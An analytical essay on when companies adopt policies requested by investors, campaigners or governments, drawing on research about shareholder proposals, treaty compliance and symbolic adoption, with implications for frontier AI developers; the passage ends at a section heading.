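# When companies adopt policies that outsiders ask for, and what this implies for AI developers

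## What it means for a company to respond to a request

Outsiders regularly ask companies to adopt particular policies. An investor might ask for a target on carbon emissions, a campaign group might ask a retailer to drop a supplier, and a government might ask a manufacturer to publish its safety tests. Scholars of management, finance and political science study these exchanges under several names, including shareholder activism and private politics (campaigning aimed at companies instead of lawmakers). Governments, researchers and campaigners now also press frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test their systems, disclose the results or slow down. One proposed explanation for why companies agree to some requests and refuse others is that they agree mainly where they have already taken a public position. Whether that is right depends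 a good deal on what counts as agreement and what it is compared with.

In 2005 the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit organisation that puts public allegations to companies and publishes their answers, asked the American jeweller Tiffany about gemstones it was importing from Burma through a loophole in US law. Tiffany replied that it would keep importing them because the law allowed it. Campaign groups noticed the reply and pressed the company to stop. Two days after the reply appeared, Tiffany announced that it would stop importing the gemstones (Thrall 2020, *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*).

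Outsiders made two requests here. The centre got the public answer it wanted. The campaign groups wanted a change in sourcing and got an announcement, which does not show that sourcing changed.

A company can also say nothing, which does it little harm when few people have heard the complaint, whereas a reply may do it a lot. In 2013 the centre approached the Korean trading company Posco Daewoo International about a small campaign group's claim that it used Uzbek cotton picked by forced labour. The company acknowledged using the cotton and described its efforts against forced labour. About two weeks later its share price was at its lowest in several months. Thrall attributes the fall to the reply, but one company's share price over two weeks is weak evidence.

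A company can also adopt a policy symbolically, by announcing it without making the changes in practice that it calls for. Adoption is substantive when the company makes those changes. Researchers whose work Columbia Business School summarises examined companies that had signed a statement on serving stakeholders. They looked at the companies' compliance with labour and environmental law, chief executives' pay and the make-up of their boards, and found no evidence that the companies followed stakeholder-serving practices before or after signing. Thrall cites a similar contrast from schemes in which companies pledge good conduct. Members of the UN Global Compact, the largest such scheme, draft human rights policies more often than other companies do. But a survey of factory workers, published by Barrientos and Smith in 2007, found no stronger labour protections at the suppliers of companies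 in the Ethical Trading Initiative, a scheme concerned with labour protections. How a company responds may also depend on how outsiders apply pressure. *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* (2019), on US oil and gas companies, argues that pressure through politics leads companies to make outward-facing statements, while protests aimed at a company lead it to change its internal practice.

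Finally, a company may sincerely adopt a policy and later withdraw it. A study that doesn't track companies after the announcement counts all of these outcomes as agreement.

A request is a specific policy, practice or disclosure that someone outside a company's management, the requester, asks the company to adopt. *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* (2026) lists religious organisations, labour unions, private individuals, pension funds and hedge funds among those who file shareholder proposals (resolutions for a vote at a company's annual meeting). A prior position is a dated public statement or commitment on the matter that the company made before the request. Both its date and whether it supported or opposed the request are essential. Tiffany, for example, had already defended its Burmese imports when the campaign groups wrote to it, so its prior position opposed their request. The company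 reversed that position within two days.

Selective responsiveness is a company's tendency to agree to some requests and not others depending on their subject, and here above all on the company's prior positions. Management scholars use "responsiveness" more loosely. Bundy, Shropshire and Buchholtz (2013), quoted in the blog post *Firm responsiveness*, define it as a company's willingness to respond thoughtfully and to commit to continued work on the issue. A courteous letter and a working group would largely meet that definition, but they may be of no use to a requester who wants a policy.

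### Three claims that look alike

People who say that companies respond where they already have a position may mean any of three things:

- Companies with a prior position agree more often than companies without one.
- A request changes the behaviour of companies with a prior position more than it changes the behaviour of others.
- The position itself causes the agreement, so that the same company would have been less likely to agree had it never spoken.

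An invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose 100 companies have a public position in favour of some policy and 100 have none.

| | Would adopt unasked | Adopt when asked | Difference made by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 companies with a prior position | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 companies without one | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Among companies that receive the request, those with a prior position adopt the policy four times as often as those without one, 40 against 10. This comparison overstates the difference in how the two groups respond to being asked, because 30 of the 40 would have adopted the policy anyway, as would 5 of the 10. The request therefore adds 10 adoptions in the first group and 5 in the second, a ratio of 2 to 1. In proportional terms, the group with a prior position has no advantage, since the request raises its adoption by a third and doubles adoption in the other group.

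If 38 of the companies with a position would adopt unasked, instead of 30, then asking adds only 2 adoptions among them, compared with 5 among the rest. The observed agreement rates don't change, and companies with a position still adopt four times as often as the rest when asked, but the next letter is now better sent to one of the rest. No amount of data on how companies answer requests can settle which version is true, because that depends on what they would have done without a request.

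Measuring a response is harder when requesters choose whom to ask. Suppose a campaign writes only to the 100 companies with a position and compares them with the 100 others. Forty of the companies it asked adopt the policy, compared with 5 of the others, so the campaign credits itself with a gain of 35 percentage points. In the original table, the request produced 10 of those points. The other 25 are a selection effect, the part of an apparent response that comes from which companies were asked or volunteered rather than from the request.

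The table does not show whether taking a public position makes a company more likely to agree to requests. A chief executive who cares about a subject may both speak about it in public and agree to requests on it, and would have agreed just as readily without speaking. A public position could also push a company towards agreement by itself, for instance by making a refusal look hypocritical. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing companies with the same inclinations, some of which had spoken publicly and some of which had not.

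### The same problem with treaties

Political scientists have debated a similar puzzle for three decades. By the early 1990s, several had noticed that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign, with very little enforcement, and had taken this as good news about international cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties require little of states.

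Downs and colleagues give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in one that made no cuts, counts few wrong notes in either, and concludes that the cuts did no harm. But orchestras choose their programmes, and those with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, so Downs and colleagues proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. If two countries each start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut much above 37%.

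The idea of depth also applies directly to companies. A request for something a company was about to do is shallow, and a requester who asks only for what companies have already endorsed will tend to get many shallow agreements.

The argument became statistical in a dispute over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict current-account payments, roughly the payments for trade and other everyday international transactions. In 2000, Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the article made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the treaty constrains states or screens for those that would have avoided restrictions anyway. She compared the usual method to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug.

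Von Stein's data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed, which counts against the view that treaties constrain states. The Fund's own practice would produce this pattern, since it usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein then estimated the decision to sign together with later behaviour, allowing the unmeasured influences on each to be correlated. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that the unmeasured factors that made a state more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. She estimates that selection accounts for between 31% and 95% of the treaty's apparent effect. The remaining effect was 13 points in a country's first year without restrictions and almost zero after that.

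Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection is a real problem but disputed nearly everything else in von Stein's argument. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments, because a government that expects to comply is more likely to sign, and once it has signed, it has a reputation to lose when circumstances change. Good behaviour before signing may even be part of the treaty's effect, if governments reform so that they can sign. They also found that one variable in her model predicts signing almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. When they removed only the correction for selection from the model, the estimated effect one year after a country's last restriction rose from about 13 points to only 16. Most of the drop from 27 therefore came from other modelling choices, such as how to allow for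 the time since a country's last restriction.

Simmons and Hopkins themselves used matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looks the same on everything measured, including its recent record of restrictions. They estimated that signing cut the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. That is close to the original figure, but the interval is very wide. Matching also accounts only for measured differences, and they found matches for only 42 to 47 of their 66 signatories. The unmatched signatories may well include countries that had changed most before they signed.

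So the size of the effect is still open, but the two groups clearly differed a great deal to begin with. Simmons and Hopkins estimated from measured characteristics that the average signatory had a 43% chance of signing in the period they examined, compared with 2% for the average comparison case. Companies with and without a public position on an issue probably differ in a similar way. If anything, a company's position is likely to bind it less than Article VIII binds a state, because a company can withdraw its position by taking down a web page, whereas a state cannot formally rescind its acceptance.

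### Looking for a direct test

A limited search found no study that groups companies by their prior position on an issue, has someone ask them for a policy on that issue, and counts how many in each group adopt it, though one may exist. Much of the related research addresses a different question. For example, *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) uses 899 campaigns against 357 companies to test whether pressure leads companies to take positions, not whether their prior positions affect how they respond to pressure.

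The closest study is Thrall's, on the UN Global Compact. To join, a company sends a letter signed by its chief executive, pays a fee of up to $20,000 a year and reports annually on its progress towards goals it sets itself. The UN does not check any of this. Thrall examined 1,515 cases in which the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre had asked one of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies to answer an allegation, and recorded whether the company replied publicly. By his most conservative estimate, Compact members were 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply than non-members (95% interval 5.2 to 24.0).

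He tried to account for the possibility that companies that join were already more willing to answer critics. His main analysis controls for fixed differences between companies. A second uses only allegations that named at least four companies, so that members and non-members faced the same complaint. A third predicts membership from how common it already was in a company's home country and industry, on the assumption that these rates affect whether a company joins but are unrelated to its own willingness to answer critics. That assumption is debatable, because companies in industries where many join may also be more used to answering. The result held in all three analyses, which is some evidence that a public commitment changes how a company behaves when someone approaches it.

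It is less clear how much this finding supports the claim about prior positions. Global Compact members have made a general pledge about good conduct, but that is not a position on cotton or gemstones. The finding also concerns replies rather than policies. Replies avoid the problem in the table above because the centre approaches only companies that have not yet answered the allegation, and few would do so unprompted. The problem remains for policies, which companies often adopt unprompted. Thrall also reports that Berliner and Prakash found in 2015 that Global Compact members improved only on issues where they were already strong and got worse where they were weak. This is consistent with selective responsiveness, although it sorts companies by their past performance and not by what they had said.

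Unlike Thrall's data, an experiment in China includes a group of companies that nobody asked. Between December 2023 and April 2024, He and Xiahou (2025), in *The Demand, Supply, and Market Responses of Corporate ESG Actions*, had assistants post 5,908 questions to 2,945 listed companies, chosen at random from 4,852, on official websites where investors question management. The questions raised concerns about the companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Companies answered 84.5% of them, close to the rate of over 85% for all questions on those sites. The comparison with the control group is more informative. Companies that received questions became 2.6 percentage points more likely to publish an ESG report, an increase of almost a tenth.

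He and Xiahou did not divide their companies by prior position, but they found that less transparent companies were more likely to respond. They explain this as signalling, because a company gains more by showing its quality when investors know little about it. Their measure of transparency covers things like ownership structure and independent directors, so it doesn't show how much a company has said publicly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that requests work best on companies that have already said the most.

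A direct test could borrow this design. Researchers would first record each company's dated statements on one issue, then send a request on that issue to a random half of the companies with a position and a random half of those without. They would follow all four groups long enough to see whether companies changed their practices and whether they later dropped any policy. This would show whether a request affects companies with a position more than others, but not whether the position causes the difference, because the positions would not be randomly assigned. Testing the cause would require something unrelated to companies' inclinations, such as a randomly timed invitation to sign a pledge, that leads some to speak and others to stay silent.

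With the adoption rates in the invented table, the test would also need roughly 1,800 companies in each of the four groups, or about 7,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10-point effect from a 5-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. That is 50% more companies than the Chinese experiment had. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, too few for such a test, so the evidence about them has to come from the dated record of particular requests.

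## Why a public position could make a company more likely to agree

Several mechanisms could make a company with a public position more likely to agree to a request. In some, the statement itself puts pressure on the company, while in others it is only a sign of something else, such as what the managers care about or what the company already does.

### The cost of being shown inconsistent

*The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) gives one account of how an old statement can bind whoever made it. It examines why the European Union opened membership negotiations with five Central and Eastern European countries in March 1998, even though most of its members had been reluctant. At the outset, only three of the twelve member states, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early and firm commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm and regional subsidies. The applicants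 had little to bargain with, since most of them did 40 to 65% of their trade with the EU and accounted on average for no more than 5% of its members' external trade. At first, as this balance of power would suggest, they got only association agreements, which eased trade without committing the EU to admit them. But in June 1993 the member states agreed that the associated countries would become members, although neither side's interests nor its bargaining power had changed enough to explain the decision.

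Schimmelfennig's explanation is rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments from shared norms. Since the 1950s the Community had presented itself as the core of a union of all free European peoples, and its founding treaty let any European state apply. Repeating this had no practical consequences during the Cold War. After 1989 the new governments in the east treated it as a real promise and pointed out that the Community was not keeping it. Members that opposed enlargement stopped objecting in public because they could not do so without damaging their credibility, a situation Schimmelfennig calls entrapment.

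Schimmelfennig argues that shaming works only on those who have already declared their support for the standard in question. Those who meant it will feel ashamed, and those who didn't will worry about their reputation. They can still try to escape by reinterpreting the standard, disputing that it applies or citing a competing value, but a clear standard makes this harder. A general statement of support may be enough. The European Community's declarations after the Cold War had not explicitly promised membership, but applicants read that promise into phrases about overcoming the division of Europe. By the same reasoning, a pledge of good conduct like the UN Global Compact's could expose a company to requests about products that the pledge doesn't mention.

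The evidence for entrapment is indirect, as Schimmelfennig acknowledges. The main sign is that opponents did not argue in public, but they would also have stayed quiet if they had changed their minds. Companies may also care less than governments do about their standing with one another. However, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) offer some experimental support for the idea that timing matters. They found that consumers judged a company more hypocritical when its statement of good intentions came before the conflicting behaviour than when it came afterwards. Their experiments measured what people thought of a company and did not test how its managers would respond.

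### Values, ability and existing practice

*Strategic Cognition and Issue Salience* (Bundy, Shropshire and Buchholtz, 2013) argues that a company's response to an issue depends on the issue's salience, meaning how far it resonates with managers and what priority they give it. Salience comes mainly from the company's identity and strategy, and less from what it would cost to address the issue. The paper uses the term "expressive salience" for issues that managers see as material to the company's core values and beliefs, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Expressive salience*. An outdoor clothing company run by climbers might agree to help protect a stretch of wilderness for this reason, even if nobody cited its earlier public statements.

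On this account, managers' concern for a subject leads to both the public position and the agreement. The position still helps a requester predict the answer, but persuading an indifferent company to make a statement would not make it more likely to agree. *Enterprise logic* (Crilly and Sloan, 2012) offers some support. It compared eight global corporations in matched pairs and linked differences in their attention to stakeholders to how their top managers understood the company's relationship with society. Eight companies are too few to show how common this is. If it is common, a company may become less willing to agree when its chief executive leaves, even if its public statement hasn't changed.

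*Willing and Able* (Durand, Hawn and Ioannou, 2017) argues that a company's response to an issue depends both on how much its managers care and on its ability to act, meaning whether managers think the benefits of committing money, people and other resources outweigh the costs. Managers who care a lot may still respond only symbolically if they think acting would take too many resources, and managers who care little may change the company's practice if they expect it to benefit the company. The paper distinguishes compliance, or meeting legal obligations, from conformity, or meeting expectations that no law imposes. Either can be symbolic or substantive, and a company can also do nothing, which makes five possible responses.

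Their model is conceptual, so it shows what to look for but not how often it happens. In the model, managers judge salience and cost issue by issue, which explains how a company can accept one request and refuse another in the same year. Managers may also misjudge, and do more or less than the company's interests justify. Public disagreement about an issue may matter less than one would expect. *Firm Engagement and Social Issue Salience, Consensus, and Contestation* (2017) examined shareholder resolutions filed between 1997 and 2009 and found that companies were likely to engage with both contested and settled social issues, though in different ways.

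A company can agree to a request most easily when it already does most of what the request calls for. A retailer that has stopped buying eggs from caged hens can sign a pledge not to buy them and change almost nothing. Companies often announce policies they have already put in place, so a public position may simply indicate the subjects on which agreeing would require little change. Requests on those subjects are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

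Requesters can also produce the pattern by choosing which companies to target. *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* suggests that stakeholders could approach the managers who are more responsive. The paper examines scattered demands, using 785 yearly observations of US companies. When shareholder proposals covered a wider mix of issues, or came from a wider mix of groups, the share of companies adopting substantive policies fell by 7 to 8 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra variety. The fall was smaller where managers or investors were already receptive, and earlier concessions, such as setting up a committee on the subject, might make a company receptive.

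If campaigners follow this advice and choose companies by their public statements, the selection effect will make positions look more influential than they are. But campaigners may equally choose the worst performers, so the direction of the effect has to be checked case by case. The same paper tries to rule out selection of the worst performers by using waves of similar proposals across many companies, so that the pressure it measures depends less on any one company's record.

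### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows how these mechanisms interact. Suppose a company that refuses a request suffers a loss B from the pressure that follows. If the refusal also contradicts its public position, it suffers a further loss H for hypocrisy. It can avoid H by withdrawing the position, but then it suffers a loss R. Doing what the request asks brings a loss C, after subtracting any benefit to the company.

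A company whose position supports the request can adopt the policy at a cost of C, refuse at a cost of B + H, or withdraw its position and refuse at a cost of B + R. It therefore adopts the policy if C is at most B plus the smaller of H and R. A company without a position adopts it if C is at most B. The table sets H at 3 and gives the cost of each company's lowest-cost option in brackets.

| | Position costly to withdraw (R = 5) | Position cheap to withdraw (R = 1) | No position |
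|---|---|---|---|
| B = 2, C = 4 | Adopts (4) | Withdraws its position and refuses (3) | Refuses (2) |
| B = 2, C = 8 | Refuses and keeps its position (5) | Withdraws its position and refuses (3) | Refuses (2) |
| B = 5, C = 4 | Adopts (4) | Adopts (4) | Adopts (4) |

A public position changes whether a company agrees only when the cost of the policy lies between B and B + min(H, R). With B at 2, that range is 2 to 5 if the position is hard to withdraw, and 2 to 3 if it is easy. All three companies agree when the cost is below 2, and none agrees when it is above 5.

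Suppose the costs of different requests are spread evenly from 0 to 10. At B = 2, a company without a position agrees to 20% of them, and a company with a position that is costly to withdraw agrees to 50%. At B = 5, the figures are 50% and 80%. At B = 10, which might represent a heavy legal penalty for refusing, both companies agree to every request, so the position makes no difference.

The mechanisms lead to different predictions because they act on different parts of the rule. Fear of looking inconsistent affects H, while managers' values and existing practice both lower C. The choice of targets changes which companies receive a request, but none of the four quantities.

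| Mechanism | Costly requests | Positions that are cheap to withdraw | Legal penalties for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of looking inconsistent | A position helps only up to B + min(H, R) | Companies withdraw them and refuse | Companies without a position catch up |
| Fit with managers' values | Companies with a position accept costlier requests, as far as managers value the issue | No effect, since managers would act anyway | Others catch up, but companies with a position may exceed the legal minimum |
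| Existing practice | The advantage ends where the request goes beyond current practice | No effect | Companies without a position have to change most |
| Receptive targets | The advantage disappears if requesters choose companies at random | Requesters lose a guide to whom to ask | The choice of targets stops mattering, because the law covers everyone |

The most useful of these tests is whether companies agree less often when a statement is easy to take back. If they don't, the fear of looking inconsistent probably explains little of their agreement.

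Unlike a penalty for refusing, a penalty for false or misleading statements raises H but not B. Suppose it raises H from 3 to 6 while B stays at 2. The company whose position costs 5 to withdraw will now accept requests costing up to 7, up from 5. The limit for the company that can withdraw its position for 1 stays at 3.

A position can also oppose the request, as Tiffany's defence of its Burmese gemstones did. To agree, the company then has to change its practice, at cost C, and reverse its position, at a further cost R. If B = 5 and C = 4, it agrees when R is 1 and refuses when R is 5. Tiffany's defence was recent, so R may have been small.

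### Announcements, silence and regulation

A company can also announce the policy and change very little. The rule leaves out this option, though it is often the easiest. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and then keep those structures separate from their daily work. Bromley and Powell (2012) described a different problem, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy does little for its stated purpose. For example, a company could run every safety test it had promised and still miss the danger the tests were supposed to find.

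Suppose an empty announcement costs 1 and outsiders expose it with probability p, in which case the company also bears both B and H. With B at 2 and H at 3, the expected cost is 1 + 5p. A company whose position is costly to withdraw would otherwise adopt the policy at a cost of 4, so it prefers the empty announcement if p is below 0.6. A company without a position would otherwise refuse at a cost of 2, so it prefers the empty announcement only if p is below 0.2. If p is 0.4, for example, the company with a position announces a policy that it does not carry out, while the company without one openly refuses. A researcher who counted announcements would wrongly conclude that the position had led the company to adopt the policy.

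More pressure can make this worse. *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* argues that companies may turn to symbolic policies when pressure is heavy and full adoption is expensive, so real change is greatest at a certain level of pressure. In the illustration, too, if the policy costs 8 and B rises from 2 to 6, the company without a position still won't adopt it, but will now make an empty announcement whenever p is below about 0.56. Outsiders who can't check what a company does may therefore gain little by pressing harder.

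Companies can also protect themselves by staying silent. Carlos and Lewis (2018) studied companies that had earned a sustainability certification but did not publicise it, and explained this silence as a way of avoiding charges of hypocrisy. In the illustration, with B at 2 and C at 4, a company that receives the request loses 4 if it has taken a position that is costly to withdraw, and 2 if it has taken none. Speaking out is therefore worthwhile only if it brings the company more than the extra loss of 2 multiplied by the chance of receiving the request. If the policy costs only 1, the company loses 1 either way, so the possibility of a request gives it no reason to stay silent.

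Because of this caution, the companies that take public positions tend to be those that would find it easy to agree, which exaggerates the apparent influence of their statements. But some silent companies already have good practices and would agree to a request about them, which makes the link between positions and agreement look weaker. Without information about companies' practices before the request, it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

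Companies sometimes agree to avoid a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether this could work, using experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. Participating companies would make their plastic containers with either 70% recycled content (the demanding version) or 30% (the modest version), and either every company in the industry took part or only half did.

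Even fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, including activists. The effect was strongest when the whole industry joined. In a summary for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) reports simulations of the political result. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, but in only 4% when the whole industry adopted a demanding programme. A modest industry-wide programme lowered the figure to 16%, achieving about four-fifths of the reduction with much less effort.

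These results come from stated opinions and simulations. They show that companies could benefit from using voluntary programmes to prevent laws, but not that such programmes have stopped particular laws or that companies adopt them for this purpose. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a formal model in which companies similarly regulate themselves to pre-empt an active regulator's rules. Where no regulator is active, they do so to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits activists and harms the companies. Self-regulation in the model saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

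This may or may not leave society worse off. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) points out that private rules may reduce transaction costs, but that the benefit may be smaller than that of government regulation and depends on companies seriously implementing the rules.

In the illustration, suppose that agreeing also saves the company an amount G by avoiding regulation. A company without a position then adopts the policy if C is at most B + G, so at B = 2 and C = 4 it agrees once G reaches 2. If companies want to forestall regulation, we would expect them to agree together, to modest requests, when a law seems likely, whether or not they had spoken before. If they agree on the same day with a government watching, their individual positions are probably not the main reason.

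Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that when a company announces goals it has not yet reached, which they call aspirational talk, the announcement can help bring about the practice it describes. Once managers have announced an ideal, employees and critics can hold them to it, and staff may begin to plan around it. If critics punish every gap between words and conduct as hypocrisy, companies may stop setting ambitious goals and announce only what they already do.

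This is close to Schimmelfennig's entrapment, but part of the pressure comes from inside the company, and it may take years to have an effect. In the study that Columbia Business School summarised, companies that signed a statement on serving stakeholders did not treat them better afterwards, which is evidence against the idea. However, the study covered only one broad statement, and a goal with a number and a date might do more. Measuring practice repeatedly after the announcement would help distinguish aspirational talk from symbolic adoption. If the talk works, the gap between what the company says and what it does should narrow even when nobody makes a new request.

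## Shareholder proposals at large US companies

To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers need a record of what outsiders asked for, when they asked and how the company answered. Most requests and replies are private. Shareholder proposals in the United States are the main exception. Securities rules require companies to include many of them in public filings, which often also contain the company's response. Researchers have used these proposals for decades to study which companies agree to what shareholders ask.

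### From filing to the board's decision

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, lets shareholders put a short proposal on the ballot for a company's annual meeting. During the years that most of the research covers, anyone who had held $2,000 of stock for a year could file one. In 2020 the SEC raised the holding period to three years for someone with only $2,000 of stock. Campaigners can still afford to buy shares just to file proposals. In 2010 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals reported holding stock in more than 80 companies (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015, *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*).

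A company that wants to exclude a proposal from the ballot must give its reasons to the SEC and the shareholder. It might argue that the subject is ordinary business for managers to decide, or that the subject matters too little to the company's finances. It can also argue that it has already substantially implemented the proposal, so a company that tries to exclude a proposal isn't always refusing to do what the shareholder wants. Until the 2026 season, companies normally asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, an assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out.

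Alternatively, the company can negotiate. If it offers enough, the shareholder withdraws the proposal before it goes to a vote. The company may offer the whole policy, part of it, or just a meeting with executives, and the terms often stay private. In 2003 Gillette conceded to a proposal about environmental risk, and the shareholder withdrew it. The SEC then allowed companies to exclude such proposals, as Mead and Willamette had both done in 2001, and Eastman Kodak had let one go to a vote in 1999. Gillette could therefore have refused easily, which suggests that it didn't much mind agreeing.

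The remaining proposals go to a vote, and the board usually recommends that shareholders reject them. Social proposals almost never win. McDonnell and colleagues cite a count in which only four of 1,181 proposals at the 250 largest US companies won a majority between 2006 and 2014. Even a majority vote rarely binds the company, so the board can usually ignore a proposal that won, and it can also choose to adopt one that lost.

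### What changed in 2026

On 17 November 2025, the SEC's staff announced that for the coming season they would stop assessing most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. They cited the large amount of guidance they had already published and a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown. They made an exception for requests arguing that a proposal is improper under state law, but *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry et al., 2026) reports that no company had yet used it.

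Companies still had to give notice when leaving out a proposal. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for doing so, the staff would reply that they did not object, without examining whether the company was right. By the time of the review, companies had filed about 191 notices. The staff replied "no objection" to 158 of them. Companies withdrew 18 and sought no reply to the other 15.

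| | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 951 | about 789 |
| Environmental proposals | 138 | 97 |
| Workforce diversity proposals | 49 | 20 |
| Lobbying proposals | 32 | 5 |
| Proposals voted on | 570 | 425 |
| Proposals that won a majority | 68 | 36 |

By these counts, 12% of proposals won a majority in 2025 and 8% in 2026, although the review's summary gives 14% and 7%. Another 66 proposals were still awaiting a vote. No environmental proposal won a majority in either year. The number of proposals about AI rose from 18 to 20, with median support of about 10%.

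Zepralka and colleagues conclude that companies did not exclude proposals at a materially higher rate than before. One reason may be that excluding a proposal without the staff's agreement left a company more exposed to a lawsuit, and a few shareholders did sue. But the change could still have had a large effect. Shareholders may not have filed proposals they expected a company to exclude, and the proposals they did file may have been the hardest to exclude.

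The fall in submissions may have other causes. In February 2025 the SEC's staff changed their guidance on when large investors must file a more demanding ownership disclosure, which made some of these investors more cautious about pressing managers in private. An executive order in December targeted proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote, and signalled that environmental and diversity issues are not financially material. One season of data is not enough to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the staff's withdrawal.

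Because of the change, exclusions in 2026 aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Before 2026, a company that left a proposal out had usually persuaded the SEC's staff first, so the exclusion reflected both the company's wishes and the staff's view of the rules. In 2026, an exclusion mostly reflected the company's choice and its willingness to risk a lawsuit.

### How companies answer after adopting a committee or a report

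McDonnell and colleagues asked whether campaigns make companies more willing to agree to later requests. They followed 300 companies from 1993 to 2009, chosen at random from those that were in the Fortune 500 at some point in that period. They found 210 boycotts in news reports, 22.4% of which ended in a concession. They took the social proposals and the companies' responses from the archives of a coalition of religious and other investors.

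Their explanation has two steps. A company under attack first defends its image by setting up a board committee on social responsibility or publishing a report on it. The committee's directors then have to answer for the company's conduct, and the report gives critics something to quote, so the company finds later requests harder to refuse. Nike did both in 2001, after decades of criticism over factory labour, and has since become one of the companies in its industry most receptive to such requests.

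The evidence for the first step is moderate. Each additional boycott or proposal in one year was associated with 16% higher odds that a company would start publishing a report the next year, and 26% higher odds that it would set up a committee. The estimate for reports is 1.9 times its standard error, which just misses the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, though the paper marks it as significant. Fewer than two in a hundred companies without a report started one in a typical year, so 16% higher odds is a small change in absolute terms.

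The kind of pressure seemed to matter too. An extra boycott was associated with 65% higher odds of a committee, while an extra proposal was associated with 21% higher odds of a report. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that boycotts threaten a company's reputation, which a committee can help manage, while proposals worry investors, who want information. They had not predicted this pattern, however, and proposals were also associated with committees in a model that estimated both decisions together.

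For the second step, they scored how each company responded to its social proposals in a given year. A withdrawal counted as positive, a vote as neutral and an attempt to exclude as negative. If *p* is the share of proposals withdrawn and *n* the share the company tried to exclude, the score is *p* − *n* multiplied by the larger of *p* and *n*. It runs from −1, when the company tries to exclude every proposal, to 1, when shareholders withdraw every proposal. If shareholders withdraw half the proposals, the company tries to exclude a quarter and the rest go to a vote, the score is (0.5 − 0.25) × 0.5, or 0.125.

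They then paired each company that adopted a committee or report with one that had been about equally likely to do so that year but did not, and compared how the two companies' scores changed from the year before adoption to the year after. The table gives the changes from their regressions. The adopters' own change is the change at the matched companies plus the difference.

| | Pairs | Change at matched companies | Change at adopters | Difference |
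|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began a report | 77 | −0.166 | +0.066 | 0.232 |
| Set up a committee | 44 | −0.126 | +0.135 | 0.261 |
| Either | 121 | −0.147 | +0.085 | 0.232 |

The differences are large. A company that had let every proposal go to a vote would have to settle nearly half of them to raise its score by 0.23. The differences also lasted, with an estimate of 0.212 four years after adoption. All the estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level, although the one for committees is only just significant.

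But much of the difference arose because the matched companies became less receptive. For reports, their decline accounts for about seven-tenths of the difference. The comparison is still sound if the adopters would have had the same decline without a report or committee. In that case, adoption mostly kept companies from becoming less receptive, which is a more modest result than the paper's statement that they "became more receptive".

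Matching also doesn't rule out the possibility that a company's leadership came to care more about social issues. A new chief executive who cares about them might set up a committee and also settle more proposals, even if the committee itself had no effect. McDonnell and colleagues checked whether companies that set up committees also improved on an independent rating of social performance, and found no significant change. They take this as evidence against the idea that the companies had simply become more responsible. The result is also discouraging for people who make requests, because the companies settled more proposals without measurably improving their conduct. But the rating is a rough measure, and the researchers had to estimate it for 1,378 of the yearly observations.

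This is limited evidence about prior positions, because the score covers every social proposal a company received, whatever the subject. If a company set up its committee after a boycott over factory labour and later settled a proposal about recycling, its score would rise just as if the proposal had been about labour. A report may contain dated statements on some subjects and none on others, but the study did not record which. The study is evidence that general commitments come before general receptivity, much like Thrall's finding on the UN Global Compact.

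In the study, companies that mostly fought proposals received an average of 1.46 social proposals a year, compared with 0.63 at companies that mostly settled. The companies that fought were larger and got more press coverage, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, these figures don't suggest that shareholders simply chose the companies most likely to agree.

### Majority votes and private talks

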